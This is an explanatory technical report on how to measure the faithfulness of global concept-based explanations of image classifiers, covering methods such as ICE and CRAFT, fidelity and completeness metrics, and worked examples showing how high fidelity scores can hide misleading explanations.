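# Measuring the Faithfulness of Global Concept-Based Explanations of Neural Networks

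## Global concept-based explanations and what it means for one to be faithful

A global concept-based explanation describes how a neural network classifies inputs of one kind, using a few concepts that people can recognise, such as "fur" or "wheel". Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take in a photograph and return a score for each label on a fixed list. The explanation for one label consists of a handful of concepts, each with a weight representing how much it counts towards the label. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) produced an explanation for "chain saw" whose concepts looked to them like the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Four of the six are not parts of a chain saw, and a developer would want to know that before relying on the classifier.

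An older family of methods produces heatmaps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Fel and colleagues repeat the common criticism that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there. Concept-based explanations try to identify what it detected. But a list of concepts is a simplified account that researchers put together after training, and it can look sensible even when the network computes something else. An explanation is *faithful* when it reflects what the network computes, so a faithful explanation of a bad classifier will show the bad reasons for its predictions.

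### Cutting the network in two

A neural network trained to classify images is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. The numbers a layer computes for a given image are that layer's activations. To build a concept-based explanation, researchers choose one layer and split the network there. The part before the split is the *feature extractor*, which turns an image into activations. The part after it is the *classifier*, which turns those activations into one raw score, or *logit*, per label. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Splitting the network this way doesn't change its output.

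Activations in early layers mostly track edges and textures, while those in late layers track larger and more recognisable things. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the method ICE, therefore splits the network near its end. In many networks, the only operations after that point are an average over all positions in the image and one weighted sum per label. Because these operations are linear, a researcher can compute exactly how much each concept contributes to a label's score. With an earlier split, the researcher could only estimate it.

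Because the network is cut at a late layer, the explanation covers only the last and simplest step of the computation. It doesn't explain how the feature extractor turns pixels into activations. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, follow the same practice and leave intermediate layers to future work, so most of what the field knows about faithfulness concerns this final step.

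### From activations to concepts

*TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared explanation methods, including ICE, on the label "Chihuahua" in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, with 32 concepts. ICE starts from a set of Chihuahua photographs and runs each through the feature extractor. A photograph of the standard size produces a 7 × 7 grid of positions, each corresponding roughly to a patch of the image, with 2,048 numbers (channels) at each position. A single channel seldom means anything to a person, so ICE looks for a small number of combinations of channels that do.

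ICE stacks all the positions from all the photographs into one table $V$, with 49 rows per photograph and 2,048 columns. It then looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to $V$:

$$V = SP + U, \qquad \text{choosing } S \ge 0,\ P \ge 0 \text{ to make } \lVert V - SP \rVert_F \text{ as small as possible.}$$

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $P$ has 32 rows of 2,048 numbers. Each row is a *concept direction*, a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept, called a "concept activation vector" (CAV) in the literature. $S$ has a row for every position in every photograph and 32 columns, and its entries are the *concept scores*, which measure how strongly each concept is present at that position. With 1,000 photographs, $V$ holds about 100 million numbers, while $S$ and $P$ together hold about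 1.6 million, so some of the information in $V$ is lost. $U$ holds what remains.

The method is called non-negative matrix factorisation because no entry of $S$ or $P$ may be negative. It suits networks of this type because their activations are never negative. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because every patch is a sum of concepts in different amounts and no concept cancels another. Principal component analysis, a more common way of compressing a table, allows negative entries, so its components can cancel each other out. Clustering, which the earlier method ACE used, puts each piece of an image into exactly one group, so a patch cannot be partly one concept and partly another.

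The arithmetic gives each concept a direction, a row of 2,048 numbers, but no name. To name a concept, Zhang and colleagues collect the photographs with the highest scores and highlight the regions where the score is high. A person then looks at the highlighted patches and guesses the label that readers see, such as "ears".

What remains is the *concept importance*, the weight that the explanation gives a concept for a class. Let $W$ be the 2,048 weights that the final layer uses for "Chihuahua", let $b$ be the constant it adds, and let a bar denote the average over the 49 positions. The Chihuahua logit for one photograph is then

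$$\text{logit} = \bar{S}\,(PW) + \bar{U}\,W + b.$$

$PW$ lists the importances of the 32 concepts. A concept has a large importance when its direction lines up with the final layer's weights for the class. The explanation's version of the logit is the sum of each concept's importance times its average score in the photograph, plus $b$. It differs from the true logit by exactly $\bar{U}W$.

A small residual $U$ does not guarantee a small $\bar{U}W$, because the part of the activations that the factorisation drops may lie along a direction that the final layer weights heavily. Kumar and Ahuja similarly note that, for explanation methods judged by how well they reconstruct activations, there is no clear way to translate an error in the activations into an error in the prediction. Evaluators therefore compare predictions.

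Doubling a concept direction and halving its scores leaves $SP$ unchanged but doubles the concept's importance, so a ranking of concepts means little until all the directions have the same length or each importance has been multiplied by a typical score for that concept. Importance can also be computed in different ways, which can rank the same concepts differently. When the classifier is not linear, Zhang and colleagues shift the activations slightly along the concept direction and average the resulting change in the logit. Fel and colleagues object that such gradients are noisy, and become noisier the further the cut is from the output. They instead vary the concept scores at random and measure the share of the output's variation due to each concept, alone or in combination with others.

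The choice of photographs also affects the explanation. Fel and colleagues use the images the network assigns to a class, whether or not a human labeller would agree, because the aim is to understand the network. An explanation of "Chihuahua" built only from correctly classified Chihuahuas would leave out whatever makes the network mistake other things for Chihuahuas.

This approach is unsupervised, meaning no one tells the method which concepts to look for. In the supervised alternative, researchers collect example images of a chosen concept, such as stripes, and train a linear separator to distinguish the network's activations on them from its activations on random images. The separator's weights serve as the concept direction. Kumar and Ahuja note that the labelled images are costly and, worse for faithfulness, that a vocabulary fixed in advance may miss things the network relies on.

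### Global or local, added afterwards or built in

A *local* explanation concerns a single prediction, while a *global* one concerns the model's behaviour in general. Researchers also apply global methods to a subgroup of the data (*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, 2025), here usually a single class. In the ICE example, the directions $P$ and the importances $PW$ are global because they are the same for every Chihuahua photograph. The scores are specific to one photograph, and multiplying a score by the corresponding importance gives a local contribution.

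People easily confuse a concept's score with its importance. Grass may fill half of a photograph and have a high score, yet add almost nothing to the "Chihuahua" logit because its importance for that class is near zero. For this reason, *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against inferring a concept's importance from the size of its value. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, distinguishes how active a concept is in an image, how relevant it is to that image's prediction, and how relevant it is to the class.

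One of Fel and colleagues' examples uses global concepts to explain a single prediction. A ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". Their method traced the prediction to two concepts from the "shovel" class: dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people tend to wear when clearing snow. This explanation is plausible, but its plausibility is no evidence that the network computed its prediction this way, which is what a faithfulness measure has to test.

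ICE and CRAFT are *post-hoc* methods, which explain a trained network without changing it. A *concept bottleneck model* instead uses concepts to make its predictions. It first predicts a set of concepts from the image (yellow belly, black crown) and then predicts the class (the bird species) from those concepts alone. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction between concepts that take part in prediction and concepts used to analyse a trained model. Kumar and Ahuja argue that bottleneck models need no check of faithfulness because the explanation is the model itself, though they add that such models often perform worse than ordinary ones.

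A *post-hoc concept bottleneck model* is made by freezing the feature extractor of an existing network, training a small projection from its activations to named concepts, and training a new classifier on top. Despite the name, the result is a new model, not an explanation of the old one. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that good accuracy in such a model proves little about its concepts. If the activations lie in a flat subspace of $m$ dimensions and the original classifier is linear up to the softmax, then projections onto $m$ or more random directions carry enough information for the new classifier to reconstruct the activations exactly and reproduce the original predictions. The paper's experiments also found that random concepts can reach competitive accuracy. In that paper, "faithful" means that a concept's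 output tracks the concept it is named after, so a "yellow belly" output tracks yellow bellies. This report uses the word in the sense given at the start, true to what the model computes.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and interpretability

*Fidelity*, the measured agreement between predictions made from the explanation and the model's own predictions, is narrower than faithfulness. The two terms are often confused, and Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) help show why in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* They surveyed the field's mathematical formulas and found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They treat "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as a single property, an explanation's ability to capture the model's true decision-making process. But for explanations that can produce their own predictions, their formula is an approximation loss, the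 difference between the explanation's output and the model's, summed over inputs, which they say simply compares two functions.

Two functions can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. A printed multiplication table and a pocket calculator give the same answer for 7 × 8, but describing how one works doesn't explain the other. Kumar and Ahuja define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's internal computation, but their formal definition counts an explanation as completely faithful if one can reproduce the model's outputs from it. This shift from computation to outputs is hard to avoid, since outputs are what anyone can compare. High fidelity is still some evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that cannot reproduce the predictions has certainly left something out, but it is weaker evidence than the word "faithful" suggests.

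*Interpretability* is a different property, which is whether the explanation means something to people. Zhang and colleagues measured both fidelity and interpretability. In their study, 157 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept out of five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, participants chose correctly 74.4% of the time with concepts from non-negative factorisation, 66.3% with clustering and 37.8% with principal component analysis. The difference between factorisation and clustering was not statistically significant for that network. Although participants did worst with its concepts, principal component analysis compressed the activations most accurately and had the best fidelity of the three.

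It is a mistake to assume that an explanation is faithful because it is easy to understand. Fel and colleagues point out that the concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), an audit of concept explanations for medical images, found that faithfulness scores within one system depended strongly on the concept under test. One type of explanation was stronger on lesions in several datasets, while another was more consistent on blood vessels. The paper recommends auditing concepts one by one.

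### What a faithfulness measure consists of

Kumar and Ahuja give a general form that covers much of the field. Write $\phi(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$ and $E(x)$ for the explanation. An evaluator who wants a number must make two choices. One is a *surrogate* $s$, a procedure that turns the explanation back into a prediction. The other is a distance $d$ between that prediction and the model's. The measure is then

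$$\text{Faith}(E; d, s) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} d\big(\phi(x),\, s(E(x))\big)\, dx,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of all inputs. Nobody can integrate over every possible image, so in practice this becomes an average over a test set. Zero means perfect agreement, although some papers turn the scale round so that 100% is best.

The faithfulness score depends on $E$, $s$ and $d$ together, and changing any of them can change it. ICE's surrogate multiplies scores by directions to rebuild the activations, then feeds these to the network's own classifier. For ConceptSHAP, another unsupervised method, the evaluators train a small extra network to rebuild the activations, and that network can learn information that was never in the explanation. The choice of $d$ matters as much. If a surrogate returns exactly half of every logit, the explanation is perfect when $d$ only compares top labels, but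 off by 50% when $d$ is the relative error in the logit. The score also depends on the test set, since a good average over Chihuahua photographs doesn't show how well the explanation would do on photographs of wolves.

The main difficulty in choosing between the candidates is that, as Kumar and Ahuja state, there is no ground truth of faithfulness to test them against. A network's weights can all be inspected, but they contain no list of concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues could use synthetic images with known concepts, but these establish only what is in the images, not how a network represents them. With matrix factorisation, the solution is also generally not unique, so several sets of concepts may fit the same activations about equally well. Without a standard, researchers have tended to invent a measure along with each method. Kumar and Ahuja list seven methods with eight different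 measures, which nobody had compared with one another.

Most of these measures, and some later ones, fall into four kinds. Fidelity measures how closely labels or logits predicted from the concepts match the model's own. Deletion tests remove concepts in order of their supposed importance and measure how fast the model's output degrades, since removing an important concept should degrade it more. Coherence, which Akpudo and colleagues proposed because they thought fidelity insufficient alone, measures how close the relationship between the explanation's predictions and the model's is to linear. Consistency measures whether a concept keeps its meaning across inputs, for example whether a direction labeled "ears" picks out ears in every photograph where it is active.

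## How to compute fidelity

Fidelity is older than concept-based explanation. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree (a flowchart of simple tests) to imitate its classifications. They measured each tree's accuracy, the percentage of test examples it classified correctly, and its fidelity, the percentage on which it gave the same class as the network. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across their four datasets.

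The two scores can differ more than expected. On a dataset of promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the network was right on 90.6% of the test examples and the tree on 87.6%. Their accuracy differed by only three points, but they disagreed on 14.3% of the examples. The tree got some examples right that the network got wrong, which partly offset its own extra mistakes. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that researchers who replace a network with a simpler stand-in mostly judge the stand-in's fidelity by the difference in prediction performance. Because a small difference in performance can hide a good deal of disagreement, as it did here, it is better to compare the predictions one by one.

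To do this for a concept-based explanation, an evaluator

1. chooses the inputs,
2. builds the surrogate, which turns concepts back into predictions,
3. chooses which of the model's outputs the surrogate has to match,
4. chooses a distance between the two outputs, and
5. averages over the inputs.

There is no standard way to make these choices. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found no agreed protocol or set of metrics. Two fidelity figures are therefore comparable only if the evaluators made the same choices.

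### Choosing the inputs and building the surrogate

Fidelity should be computed on images that the explanation method has not seen. Otherwise the score would partly reflect how well the concepts fit the images they came from. Zhang and colleagues fitted their concepts on the training images and measured fidelity on the test or validation images. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* defines every error relative to a probability distribution over inputs, so the errors depend by definition on the test set.

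The surrogate in ICE, Zhang and colleagues' method, works in three stages. An image goes through the feature extractor $E$ as usual. A step $R$ then encodes the activations as concept scores. For a new image the concept directions stay fixed, and the algorithm only looks for the non-negative scores that best reproduce the image's activations. A second step $R'$ decodes the scores by multiplying them by the concept directions, which gives an approximate copy of the activations. Finally the network's own classifier $C$ turns the copy into logits:

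$$\hat F(i) = C\big(R'(R(E(i)))\big).$$

The original model is $F(i) = C(E(i))$, so the two models differ only in the step through the concepts. Any information the concepts don't capture is lost, and the prediction changes if the classifier relied on it.

With a linear classifier, the surrogate's logit is the weighted sum of concept scores described earlier. Suppose an explanation has two concepts, "ears" with importance 2 and "snout" with importance 1, and the final layer adds a constant of 1. For a photograph with average scores of 3 for "ears" and 2 for "snout", the surrogate's logit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 9. If the network's own logit is 10, the difference of 1 comes from the part of the activations that the two concepts do not capture.

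The classifier's linearity matters here because an explanation usually shows a contribution for each concept, and readers will assume that the contributions add up to the prediction. *A Unifying Framework* proves that when decoding and classifying are both linear, three common ways of computing contributions agree, and the contributions plus the constant add up exactly to the surrogate's prediction. The fidelity score then also applies to the contributions that readers see. With a non-linear classifier, the contributions may not add up to the surrogate's prediction, and this error is in addition to the surrogate's error in approximating the network.

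Evaluators can also keep the concepts fixed and change the surrogate. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) compares two surrogates that use ICE's concepts for a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of birds. One is ICE's linear model, which uses the network's own final weights and needs no training. The other is a decision tree trained to predict the network's labels from the concept scores. Averaged over settings with 5 to 30 concepts and 4 to 14 bird species, the linear surrogate agreed with the network on 88.93% of images and the tree on 78.71%.

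With only five concepts, the ranking suggested by the averages reversed. The linear surrogate's agreement dropped sharply, and more so as the number of species grew, to 20% or less at worst, while the tree's never fell below 50%. This is probably because the tree was fitted to the scores it had, whereas the linear surrogate relied on weights suited to the full activations. Whatever the reason, the same kind of concepts from the same network can look faithful or unfaithful depending on the surrogate.

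### Choosing which output to match

A network's output can mean either the label it predicts or the full list of class scores that determines that label. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines three levels of how closely an explanation must match the network's output. Its explanations use concepts that people have labelled in a set of images (the probe dataset), but the distinction also applies to discovered concepts.

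The weakest requirement is that the explanation predicts the same label as the model on the probe images. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this suits end users, who want to know why they got a particular prediction. A stronger requirement is that the explanation reproduces all of the model's scores on the probe images. This suits developers, who can diagnose a model better if they also see how close the other classes came. The strongest requirement is that the explanation reproduces all of the model's scores on every possible image. Ramaswamy and colleagues set this aside as intractable, because it would mean minimising the error even on images nobody has collected.

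They tested the effect of this choice on a network that recognises types of scene, such as bedrooms and kitchens. They trained some explanations to match the network's full scores and others to match only its label, then measured the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's. For 20 scene types, when concept values could be any number, the distance was 2.20 for explanations trained on the full scores and 23.80 for those trained on the label. When concept values could only be yes or no, the distances were 4.12 and 60.43. Some gap is expected, since only the first group was trained to match the scores, but its size shows that an explanation trained only to give the right label can have scores far from the network's.

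The choice of what to match also changed the explanations. With yes-or-no concepts, the three most heavily weighted concepts for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" (with a negative weight) and "pillow" when the explanation had to match the full scores. When it only had to match the label, they were "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". Ramaswamy and colleagues compared six settings, which differed in what the explanation had to match and how it encoded concepts. For the 20 scene types, two settings typically shared just one of their ten most important concepts.

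### Label agreement and relative error

Zhang and colleagues defined two measures of fidelity for ICE. The first follows Craven and Shavlik and is the share of images $I$ on which the surrogate and the model give the same label:

$$\text{label agreement} = \frac{\#\{i \in I : F(i) = \hat F(i)\}}{\#I}.$$

Label agreement runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It ignores any error too small to change the label.

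The second measure compares scores. Write $z_i$ for the model's logit for one class on image $i$, before the softmax, and $\hat z_i$ for the surrogate's:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sum_i |z_i - \hat z_i|}{\epsilon + \sum_i |z_i|}.$$

The $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and colleagues preferred this measure to the squared error because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which makes it easier to interpret. For example, multiplying both the model's and the surrogate's scores by ten leaves it unchanged.

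The formula for relative error appears under the name "fidelity", but lower values are better, which causes confusion. Akpudo and colleagues report fidelities of 95.2% for ICE and 97.9% for their own method in one comparison, and treat the higher figure as better. These can't be relative errors, because a relative error of 95% would mean that the surrogate's mistakes were almost as large as the scores themselves. A paper that reports "95% fidelity" for scores must mean one minus the relative error, so the relative error is 5%.

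The relative error has no upper limit, so one minus the relative error can be negative. A surrogate that returns three times every score has a relative error of 2, which gives −1. A surrogate that always returns zero has a relative error of 1, which gives 0.

Papers can also average the errors differently. Zhang and colleagues add up the errors for a class and divide by the sum of the scores. Kumar and Ahuja restate the measure as the average of each image's relative error, which gives more weight to images with low scores, where a modest error is proportionally large.

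### A worked example

Suppose a model scores four images 10, 8, 6 and 4 for the target class. A rival class scores 5.5 on every image, both in the model and in every surrogate. The model therefore gives the first three images the target label and the fourth the rival label. Four explanations produce the following scores for the target class.

| | Scores for the four images | Relative error | One minus relative error | Label agreement |
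|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10, 8, 6, 4 | | | |
| A (close) | 9, 9, 7, 3 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 100% |
| B (half scale) | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| C (constant) | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 75% |
| D (reversed) | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 50% |

Each of A's four scores is off by 1, so the errors add up to 4. Dividing this by the sum of the model's scores, 28, gives 0.14. A's scores are above 5.5 for the first three images and below it for the fourth, so A labels all four correctly. B's scores are all below 5.5, so B gives every image the rival label, which is correct only for the fourth.

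C beats B on both measures, 0.71 to 0.50 and 75% to 25%, which is odd because C returns the same number for every image and so cannot explain why one image scores higher than another. B puts all four images in the right order with the right proportions between them, and its only fault is that its scores are half what they should be.

Averaging the relative errors of the individual images, as in Kumar and Ahuja's version, gives 0.84 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.66 for C and 0.33 for D. The order is the same, but D drops ten points because its largest relative error is on the lowest-scoring image.

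B also scores poorly on other distances. *ConceptSMILE*, which measures fidelity around one image at a time, uses the mean squared error, the mean absolute error and $R^2$, along with versions that give more weight to inputs close to the original. $R^2$ is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the model's average score. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.80 for A, 0 for C, −1.70 for B and −3.00 for D. $R^2$ has the advantage of giving 0 to an explanation that always guesses the average. C does this, since it always predicts 7, the model's average score, but the flipped relative error gives it a respectable-looking 0.71.

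The relative error also depends on the zero point of the scores. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The errors in the example stay the same, but the model's scores now add up to 68, so one minus the relative error rises from 0.71 to 0.88 for C and from 0.43 to 0.76 for D. Evaluators who report this measure should therefore also report the score of a constant explanation on the same images.

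### Zhang and colleagues' experiment

Zhang and colleagues used the two measures to compare three ways of finding concepts: non-negative matrix factorisation, principal component analysis and clustering. They tested these on two ResNet-50 models, one that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes (23.85% error) and one that sorts them into the 200 bird species of the CUB dataset (15.81% error). They built a separate explanation for each class from that class's images, with 5 to 50 concepts in steps of 5, which took around 1,000 hours of computing.

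They computed label agreement with only the top five classes as candidates, which leaves fewer ways for the surrogate to disagree. They computed relative error only for the true class of each image, then averaged over classes. Their scores therefore don't show how well the explanations reproduced the ImageNet model's other 999 logits for each image, and Ramaswamy and colleagues' second strength of matching would require reproducing those too.

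Principal component analysis had the best fidelity on both measures. Non-negative factorisation came close, though it fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was worst. More concepts gave better fidelity on both measures. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ranking to the restrictions on each method. Clustering keeps the least information because it assigns each patch to a single group. Non-negative factorisation keeps more, but it cannot use negative numbers or add a constant offset, and it has to find a new set of directions each time the number of concepts increases. Principal component analysis has none of these restrictions, and it adds the next most useful direction to those it already has.

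People found the concepts from the method with the best fidelity hardest to recognise, so this experiment does not support choosing concepts by fidelity alone. Fidelity is more useful for choosing the number of concepts once the method is fixed. An evaluator can decide how much error is acceptable and add concepts until the error falls below that level.

Zhang and colleagues also used the surrogates as classifiers and measured their accuracy against the true labels. With 30 or more concepts, factorisation and principal component analysis lost 2–5% in accuracy compared with the original network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that where correct explanations matter most, the surrogate could replace the network's final layers. The explanation would then have perfect fidelity, because the surrogate would be making the predictions itself.

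### Completeness and the learned decoder

In ICE, the concept directions that define the scores also turn them back into activations, so no separate decoder has to be trained. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) instead train a decoder to test whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the prediction. They point out that ten concepts, each important by itself, may still leave most of the prediction unexplained.

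Their example is a model whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept is present can predict the output exactly, but if even one is unknown, their accuracy drops to 50%, however many concepts there are.

The completeness score measures how much of the model's accuracy can be recovered from the concept scores:

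$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{\Pr\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}.$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its true label, $f$ is the whole model and $h$ its classifier, $v(x)$ are the concept scores, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The decoder $g$ turns concept scores into activations, and $\sup_g$ means that the formula uses the best possible decoder. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network with 500 hidden units as the decoder. They keep the model's own classifier after the decoder so that the score still depends on the model under study, and because training only the decoder takes much less computation than training a whole new network.

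Subtracting $a_r$ puts random guessing at 0 and the model's own accuracy at 1. In the odd-or-even example, all but one of the concepts have a completeness of 0, although their raw accuracy is 50%. Yeh and colleagues also applied the score to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy, and four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Random guessing between two labels is right half the time, so 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or just under 89%, which is close to the network's own accuracy.

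*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends using the score to check concepts that people have chosen by hand, and labeling more concepts if it is too low. Someone has to train the decoder first, which *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes can take a long time. For the simplest case, one yes-or-no concept and a model with a yes-or-no output, that paper shows that the best possible accuracy follows directly from how often the model outputs "yes" with and without the concept. Suppose the concept is present in half of the images, and the output is "yes" for 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Guessing "yes" when the concept is present and "no" otherwise then matches the output 85% of the time. If the output is instead "yes" for 60% of the images without the concept, the best guess is "yes" for every image, so knowing the concept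 doesn't improve accuracy even though the model's output clearly varies with it.

Unlike fidelity, Yeh and colleagues' completeness score compares the decoded predictions with the true labels. If the model is wrong on 10 images out of 100 and the surrogate is wrong on a different 10, completeness is a perfect 1, but the two may disagree on 20 images. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) reports both kinds of number for networks trained to predict and explain at once. On ImageNet, the network was right on 65.09% of images, and predictions from its concepts alone were right on 59.73%, which the paper calls "faithfulness". The two sets of predictions agreed on 90.22% of images, which it calls "fidelity". Readers therefore have to check which comparison a paper means by either term.

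*A Unifying Framework* relates the two kinds of decoder by measuring both against the model's own output. Its fidelity error is the root mean squared difference between the model's output and the prediction from the method's own decoder and the model's classifier. Its completeness error is the smallest such difference that any function of the concept scores could achieve. The method's own surrogate is one of those functions, so

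$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

The reconstruction error is the root mean squared difference between the original activations and the decoded copy. The constant $L$ is the largest factor by which the classifier can magnify a change in the activations. For a single logit and a linear classifier acting on averaged activations, $L$ is the length of the class's weight vector. Fidelity is therefore perfect when the copy is perfect, but a good copy guarantees good fidelity only if $L$ is not too large.

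### What fidelity captures

The first inequality helps to interpret the worked example if we treat each explanation's prediction as its only concept score and allow any function that turns this score back into the model's score.

| | Fidelity error | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|
| A (close) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| B (half scale) | 3.67 | 0 |
| C (constant) | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| D (reversed) | 4.47 | 0 |

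Doubling B's numbers gives the model's scores exactly, and so does subtracting D's numbers from 14. Neither has lost any information. A has lost a little, because it gives 9 to both the first and the second image and no function can tell them apart again. C has lost everything except the average. (With only four images a flexible decoder could simply memorise the answers, so in practice the evaluator must train the decoder on some images and test it on others.)

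High fidelity means that the concept scores keep the information needed for the prediction, at least for the test images. The classifier receives only the copy decoded from these scores, so it can reproduce the model's predictions image by image only if the encoding preserved the differences between images. Doing this with 30 concepts in place of 2,048 channels is an achievement. Fidelity does not test the importances the explanation assigns to its concepts, because ICE's surrogate never uses them as a separate input.

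Low fidelity is harder to interpret because the concepts may have lost the information, as in C, or kept it in a form that the surrogate uses incorrectly, as in B and D. The completeness error distinguishes the two cases. If it is low while the fidelity error is high, the evaluator should look for a fault in the surrogate, such as B's missing factor of two. If both errors are high, the explanation needs more concepts or different ones.

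## What a high fidelity score can hide

Evaluators look for the fault behind a low fidelity score but usually accept a high one, even though an explanation can score high while misdescribing the network. The surrogate may supply information that the explanation lacks, the evaluator may have compared too few outputs, or the error may not show up on the test images.

### When the surrogate does the work

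A concept-based explanation is supposed to let a person work out the prediction from the concepts, so Kumar and Ahuja treat the surrogate as a model of the arithmetic a reader would do in their head. In the earlier example, where "ears" scores 3 and "snout" scores 2, a reader can multiply each score by the concept's importance, add the products and the constant, and get 9.

In Kumar and Ahuja's tests, the learned decoder that Yeh and colleagues use to measure completeness needed about a million trained parameters and 205 million arithmetic operations per image. A person given concept scores such as "ears 3, snout 2" could not repeat that calculation, so a high completeness score shows only that a computer can get from the concepts to the prediction.

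ICE's surrogate needs 614,000 operations, and Kumar and Ahuja object to it on the same grounds. The objection is weaker here because, with a linear classifier, the surrogate's output equals the weighted sum a reader would compute with the right importances.

A trained component can also make good predictions from concepts that are wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, where they knew every concept. They learned the concept directions from images that looked quite different, such as abstract patterns, then trained a new classifier on the resulting concept scores, which was right on 100% of the images. When they replaced it with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes (red, striped and square means "red striped square"), accuracy fell to 21%. The trained classifier had learned to compensate for the bad concept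 scores, so its accuracy did not reveal them.

Many readers may struggle to use even a plain weighted sum of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to predict a model's output. Those given explanations made of eight concepts were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those shown example images instead. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when there were eight to look for and 56.8% when there were 32. Adding concepts tends to raise fidelity, so an evaluator can improve the score while making the explanation harder to use.

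### When the score leaves out the importances

ICE's surrogate doesn't use the importances printed next to the concept names. If a coding error swapped them, readers would see 1 for "ears" and 2 for "snout". They would conclude that the network relies mainly on the snout, and would calculate an output of 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 8. The surrogate would still return 9, so the fidelity score wouldn't change.

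This matters because people often want an explanation to show how important each concept is. The developer who found a human head among the "chain saw" concepts needs to know how much it affects the prediction. The ranking can be wrong even without a coding error, since the methods of computing importance can disagree.

### When the test covers one class

Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 9 for "wolf", 8.5 for "husky" and 1 for "toaster", and a surrogate returns 9, 1 and 8.5 for the same classes. The two agree on the label, and the relative error on the "wolf" logit is zero, so the surrogate scores perfectly on both of ICE's measures. But the network gave "husky" a probability of 38%, and the surrogate gives that probability to "toaster". Anyone using the explanation to find out what the network confuses with wolves would wrongly conclude that it was toasters rather than huskies.

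The choice of test images, like the choice of outputs, can hide an explanation's flaws. ICE builds its "Chihuahua" explanation from Chihuahua photographs, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on other Chihuahua photographs. If the network labels 95 out of 100 of them "Chihuahua", a surrogate that always outputs "Chihuahua" agrees with the network on 95 without using any concepts. Similarly, the constant explanation C in the worked example did well on relative error because a class's logits often vary little among its own images. Testing only on Chihuahua photographs also doesn't show whether the explanation's "Chihuahua" score stays low for a wolf or a muffin.

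### When one concept stands in for another

Suppose a network ignores the background of a photograph and labels it "cattle" if it contains a cow. The cattle logit is 10 with a cow and 2 without, and the rival label's logit is always 5.5. An explanation gives "grass" as the only concept, so its surrogate returns a cattle logit of 10 with grass and 2 without. The test set has 100 photographs.

| Photographs | Number | Network (uses "cow") | Surrogate (uses "grass") |
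|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 48 | 10 | 10 |
| Cow on a beach | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Street, no cow, no grass | 50 | 2 | 2 |

The network and the surrogate give the same label to 98 of the 100 photographs. The errors add up to 16 and the network's logits to 600, so one minus the relative error is 97.3%. Both figures are high even though the explanation is wrong about the only thing it describes. Testing on 10,000 photographs in the same proportions would give the same result. This test set has no empty meadows, so the network and the surrogate disagree only on cows without grass. On a test set made entirely of cows on beaches, agreement would be zero.

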